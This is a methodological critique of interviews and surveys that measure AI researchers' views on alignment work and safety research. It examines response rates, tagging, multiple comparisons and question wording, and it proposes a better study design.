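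Other answers from the 46 narrow this range. Sixteen of them said that advanced AI would never come, and all five people who shared that view and gave a usable answer said no. If those 16 would also have said no, the upper limit drops to 46 of 97, or 47%. The 46 as a group were probably no keener than the 51 classified people, because Gates mostly skipped doubters. If so, the upper limit drops to 31%, the share among those 51, and the share among all 97 was between 16% and 31%.

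That range covers only the people Gates interviewed. Gates recalls that fewer than 5% of the researchers emailed replied, so without further assumptions the share among everyone emailed could be from about 1% to 98%. Including the five recommended researchers may also raise the lower figure. If all five were among the 16, only 11 of the 92 randomly chosen people (12%) were open to alignment work.

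Uneven questioning also distorts comparisons between groups. Of the 51 classified people, 25 (49%) had heard of AI alignment, compared with 15 (33%) of the 45 unclassified people whose awareness Gates had coded. If Gates mainly put the question to people new to the term who seemed receptive, their measured interest is too high, which could hide a real effect of awareness. This makes the finding that knowing the term made no difference to people's willingness to start less secure.

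The 41% who said they had changed their minds are a selected group too. Gates explicitly asked about this only in later interviews, after presenting the arguments dozens of times and probably getting better at it. The team added some tags to the earlier interviews afterwards.

### Tagging and the interviewer's influence

Huang did most of the tagging, knowing people's other answers, and Gates did not check all of it. The project did not publish how often two taggers would agree, and some agreement happens by chance. If two people each labelled a random 31% of interviewees "interested", they would agree 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²), so 80% agreement would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Moving one person into or out of the "interested" category changes the 31% by two points, so three doubtful cases could change it by six.

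Taggers who knew a person's beliefs could have created a false link between those beliefs and interest in alignment work, while random tagging mistakes would weaken any real link. The team found almost no link, so the first kind of error can't have been large in this comparison, but the second kind may have hidden a real one. The follow-up email doesn't have this problem because people answered yes or no themselves.

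Results for research areas also depend on the team's judgement about how to sort people into those areas. It sorted them by what they said in the interview and by their online profiles, and the two methods did not match closely. The team trusted the profiles more, partly because they gave a stronger correlation across areas between rejecting one of Gates's arguments and rejecting the other (0.55, compared with 0.43 for the interviews).

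Gates had also just spent a good part of the conversation presenting reasons to worry about advanced AI, and was paying the interviewees. People tend to be agreeable in that situation, which probably raised the number who accepted the arguments and the number who said they might work on alignment. The 35 answers counted as a "no" are more believable because people gave them despite some social pressure to show interest. Their reasons are still doubtful, since someone who wants to refuse politely will choose a reason that doesn't offend.

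Answers about the alignment argument are also hard to interpret because its wording combines two claims, that systems will miss their designers' exact intentions and that this is dangerous. A researcher who has watched many models go wrong could find the first claim obvious and the second far-fetched, and the tag "valid" doesn't show which one they had in mind. This may be why at least 18 people both accepted and rejected the argument, and it may help explain why acceptance was so weakly related to interest in the work.

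### Several hundred correlations

Gates's team compared 12 of the interviewees' answers with 31 facts about their backgrounds, such as research area, country and seniority. By chance alone, about 19 of the 372 resulting correlations would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance, and 17 did. When the team repeated the exercise with research areas taken from people's profiles, 26 of 360 correlations passed, compared with about 18 expected by chance. These comparisons are rough because some of the 12 answers overlap, so chance results tend to come in groups. The team itself warned that it wouldn't be fair to call the results significant.

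One standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00013. None of the first 372 correlations passes. The strongest, between a university's rank and acceptance of both arguments, has a p-value of 0.0018, more than ten times the threshold. Only two of the other 360 pass, and both concern whether researchers who work on inference were likely to have heard of alignment. The apparent tendency of computational neuroscientists and biologists to act after the interview does not pass, with a p-value of 0.0007.

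The correction is strict, so it rejects some real relationships along with the false ones. Results that fail it are best treated as hypotheses to test with new participants.

The team also compared nine of the main answers with each other, which makes 36 pairs and lowers the significance threshold to 0.0014. Two pairs pass. In one, people who had heard of alignment had also heard of AI safety, which is true almost by definition. In the other, people who said they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (p = 0.0004). Newcomers to alignment were more likely to act (p = 0.03) and interested people were less likely to act (p = 0.049), but neither result passes.

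### What a low response rate allows

The surveys reached many more people than the interviews, but most of the researchers invited didn't reply to them either. Suppose 10% of researchers reply to a survey and 70% of them want more safety research. Those respondents make up 7% of everyone invited, so the true share could be anywhere from 7%, if no one else wants more safety research, to 97%, if everyone else does. This range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't reply, so a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it.

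The table applies this calculation to the four surveys in which a majority wanted more safety research. Its last column shows how low support among nonrespondents would have to be for the overall majority to disappear. In 2023, for example, 15% of those invited responded, and 70% of respondents wanted more. The overall share would fall to 50% only if support among nonrespondents were about 46%.

| Survey | Responded | Wanted more safety research | Possible range without assumptions | Support among nonrespondents that would bring the total to 50% |
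|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 17% | 68% | 12–94% | 46% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 17% | 69% | 12–95% | 46% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% | 70% | 11–95% | 46% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 10% | 72% | 7–97% | 47% |

In each survey, nonrespondents would have to be more than 20 points less supportive than respondents. A gap that large is possible, but only if people's opinions were strongly related to whether they replied. The extremes of the range would require a much stronger relationship, because every nonrespondent would have to hold the same opinion.

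People who start a survey but don't finish it cause a similar problem. Grace and colleagues report that 95% of respondents finished the 2023 survey, but only 73% finished the 2022 one. In the worst case, where the question about priority came last in 2022 and everyone who left early opposed more safety research, support among those who started would have been about 50% instead of 69%. The early samples for this question were also small, with 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022. Allowing for chance, the 20-point rise between those years could have been anywhere from about 11 to 29 points.

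### Comparing people who replied with people who didn't

Zhang and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of 446 randomly sampled people who had not replied to their 2019 survey, though they could not learn these people's opinions. Respondents and nonrespondents were similar in gender (91% and 89% men) and in the region of their first degree. The clearest differences were in career stage and workplace. Respondents were more likely to be PhD students (33% against 20% of nonrespondents) and academics (80% against 68%), and their average h-index was lower (14.4 against 19.7).

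These differences affect the results only if the groups hold different opinions. PhD students made up about 22% of everyone invited in 2019 but 33% of respondents. If they were 20 points more likely than others to want more safety research, their overrepresentation would have raised the result by about two points. Correcting for that would still leave a large majority wanting more.

*FAQ* (Grace, 2025) gives similar figures for the 2023 round. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower reply rate would shift the overall result by less than one point even if women and men differed by 20 points. People who took their first degrees in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting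 for their lower reply rate would make researchers as a whole look slightly more worried.

Such checks show why the worst-case range is too pessimistic. If people who reply resemble those who don't in career stage, region and sex, then ordinary circumstances, such as having 15 minutes free or wanting the $50, probably explain most decisions to reply. But two PhD students of the same age in the same country can hold opposite opinions about AI risk, which their public profiles wouldn't reveal, and the one who cares about it may be more willing to reply.

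AI Impacts tried to keep the subject of its surveys from affecting who responded. It introduced the 2022 questionnaire as "a study of progress in artificial intelligence", and the 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey (15%) left without answering anything. Grace points out that they could have seen at most three pages of questions, and that only the third mentioned human extinction.

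Grace accepts that AI safety specialists are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Grace uses this to defend the estimates of extinction risk, but it also limits how much these respondents could have inflated the 70% who wanted more safety research. If all of them wanted more, excluding them would lower the figure to about 67%.

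Grace's other main check is less convincing. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. But a median can stay the same while opinions change a lot, because so many people answer with round numbers. Between 2022 and 2023, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Comparing the full range of answers from the two groups would be a better test.

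### The dispute over the extinction questions

The strongest public criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is about their questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to outperform people at every task, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

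The assumption appears in the question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, but not in the three versions of the question about human extinction or similar disempowerment, which concern "future AI advances" or people's inability to control advanced AI. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome with the assumption, and between 41% and 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment without it. The assumption therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the answers.

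Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Everyone who finished was also asked two questions about outcomes as severe as extinction, and the medians were 5% or 10% on every version. This is a good reply to the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but a weaker reply to Dietterich's complaint about the survey's overall emphasis, which all four versions share.

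Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when. Grace concedes much of this. The phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers several kinds of disaster, and some respondents wrote comments about risks other than extinction. A headline that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates their answers.

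People may also be bad at giving small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who had not. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that people who mean a tiny chance would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of its next respondents the same examples.

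The dispute matters more for claims about how many researchers fear a catastrophe than for the finding that a majority want more safety research. The question about priority involves no probabilities and does not require assuming that advanced AI will exist. Zhang and colleagues left existential risk out of their examples of safety research and still found 68% support.

### Sponsors and missing voices

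Critics also point to the surveys' funding. Coefficient Giving helped fund both the 2023 AI Impacts survey and Zhang and colleagues' survey, so although the two agree, they were not funded independently. Zhang and colleagues also received funding from the Minerva Research Initiative and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. Grace answers that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so researchers have little reason to please any particular funder. She also argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose.

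This is a reasonable defence against the charge of deliberate distortion, but funders can still influence a field's evidence by helping to decide which questions get asked. Researchers know a great deal about conference authors' estimates of extinction risk but very little about what would make those authors change topic.

Sponsors can also affect who replies. The 2022 invitation carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Markus Anderljung, one of Zhang's co-authors, asked whether this had influenced who chose to respond. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *2022 AI expert survey results*, replied for AI Impacts that it probably had no data on this and that he knew no good way to measure it. Grace later reported that she had tried several logos that year, and that each got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. She does not call this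 a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email. Even equal response rates wouldn't show that the same kinds of people had replied.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that surveys like this attract junior people, and the lower h-index of Zhang and colleagues' respondents suggests she was right. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so a junior sample should distort those estimates less. Mitchell also noted that AI Impacts left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well want more safety research but dislike the focus on extinction, so including them could change the majority's reasons more than its size.

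Researchers at the leading AI companies are harder to reach in all of these studies. In Zhang and colleagues' data, people in industry made up 35% of respondents and 36% of nonrespondents, so those on the mailing list were about as likely to reply as anyone else. But the list leaves out company researchers who don't publish, and the worst-case ranges in the table do not account for them.

Gates's interviews had the same gap. Of the 28 interviewees who worked in industry, half were at companies with more than 50,000 employees, and the published data don't show how many of them worked on the most advanced models. This weakens any conclusion about people who say they are not at the forefront of research, since the interviews can't show what people at the forefront would have said. Company researchers might be more willing to work on safety, since their employers have the models and the jobs,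 but they might also have more to lose by criticising their employers' plans.

### Reasons and choices

Respondents can say that society should do more safety research without having to do anything about it, and they can predict their own behaviour without having to follow through. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Fewer than 1% of those who opposed such work said they would do nothing. The survey did not measure what people did when they faced this choice. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon project, but signing a petition takes far less courage than giving up a job.

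Gates's interviewees were more restrained, since most of those with a usable answer did not offer to work on alignment. The likely error is in the reasons they gave, because "I have other research priorities" sounds more respectable to a stranger than "I want tenure" or "my friends would laugh." The interviews therefore probably overstate how often people stay away for lack of interest or skill. Interviewees may also not know their own reasons.

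The same doubt applies to favorable answers. The 15% of interviewees who reported a new action and the 78% of Arkose's respondents who said a call sped up their involvement were describing the effect of a conversation to the people who arranged it. Neither Gates nor Arkose has published a check of these reports against later papers or job changes.

### How old the answers are

The interviews date from before ChatGPT, and AI Impacts fielded its latest published survey in December 2024, nearly two years ago.

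Some findings go out of date faster than others. Researchers who in 2022 thought advanced AI was 50 years away may have changed their minds since. But having other interests, or a supervisor with other plans, could keep someone from safety work in any year. Support for more safety research was steady from 2022 to 2024, so it is probably similar today.

### A study that would do better

A better study would start with a random sample of researchers, drawn from recent conference authors and, as far as possible, from staff lists of the leading AI companies. Everyone would answer identically worded questions before hearing any arguments about risk. They would read a definition of alignment with examples, then say how likely they were to spend at least a fifth of their time on it within two years. They would also divide 100 research grants among safety and other areas, which would make them decide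 which areas should get less.

A random half could then read a short case for concern before everyone answers again. Comparing the halves would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of being asked twice. Two people who had not seen the other answers would tag any written replies, and the researchers would publish how often the two agreed.

The study could use a list to estimate how many people have reasons they are embarrassed to admit. Half the respondents would see four ordinary reasons for not working on safety and say only how many apply to them. The other half would see the same four plus "I worry what colleagues would think". If the averages were 1.6 and 1.9, the difference would imply that about 30% of people hold the extra reason, without any individual having to admit it.

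To deal with nonresponse, the organisers could follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. If 15% of researchers answer at first, and offering $500 and making a phone call then persuades 60% of a random sample of the rest, the share of researchers whose opinion is still unknown falls from 85% to 34%, because the sample represents all nonrespondents. The worst-case range narrows by the same amount.

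The most important addition would be an outcome that doesn't depend on what people say. Three years later, the organisers could look up respondents' papers and jobs and count how many had moved into safety. If a fifth of the sample was interested in safety, and 20% of that group published a safety paper compared with 10% of the rest, the study would need about 575 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a 15% response rate, it would have to invite nearly 4,000 people, fewer than AI Impacts invited in 2022.

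Some of this could be done now. AI Impacts could check whether the people who replied in 2023 have since published safety papers at a higher rate than those who didn't. This would show whether people drawn to safety were more likely to reply, without linking anyone's name to their answers. Gates could look up what the 13 interested people and the 35 in the "no" category work on now, since they have had more than four years to change direction. With so few people, only a large difference would be convincing, but the work would take only a few days.
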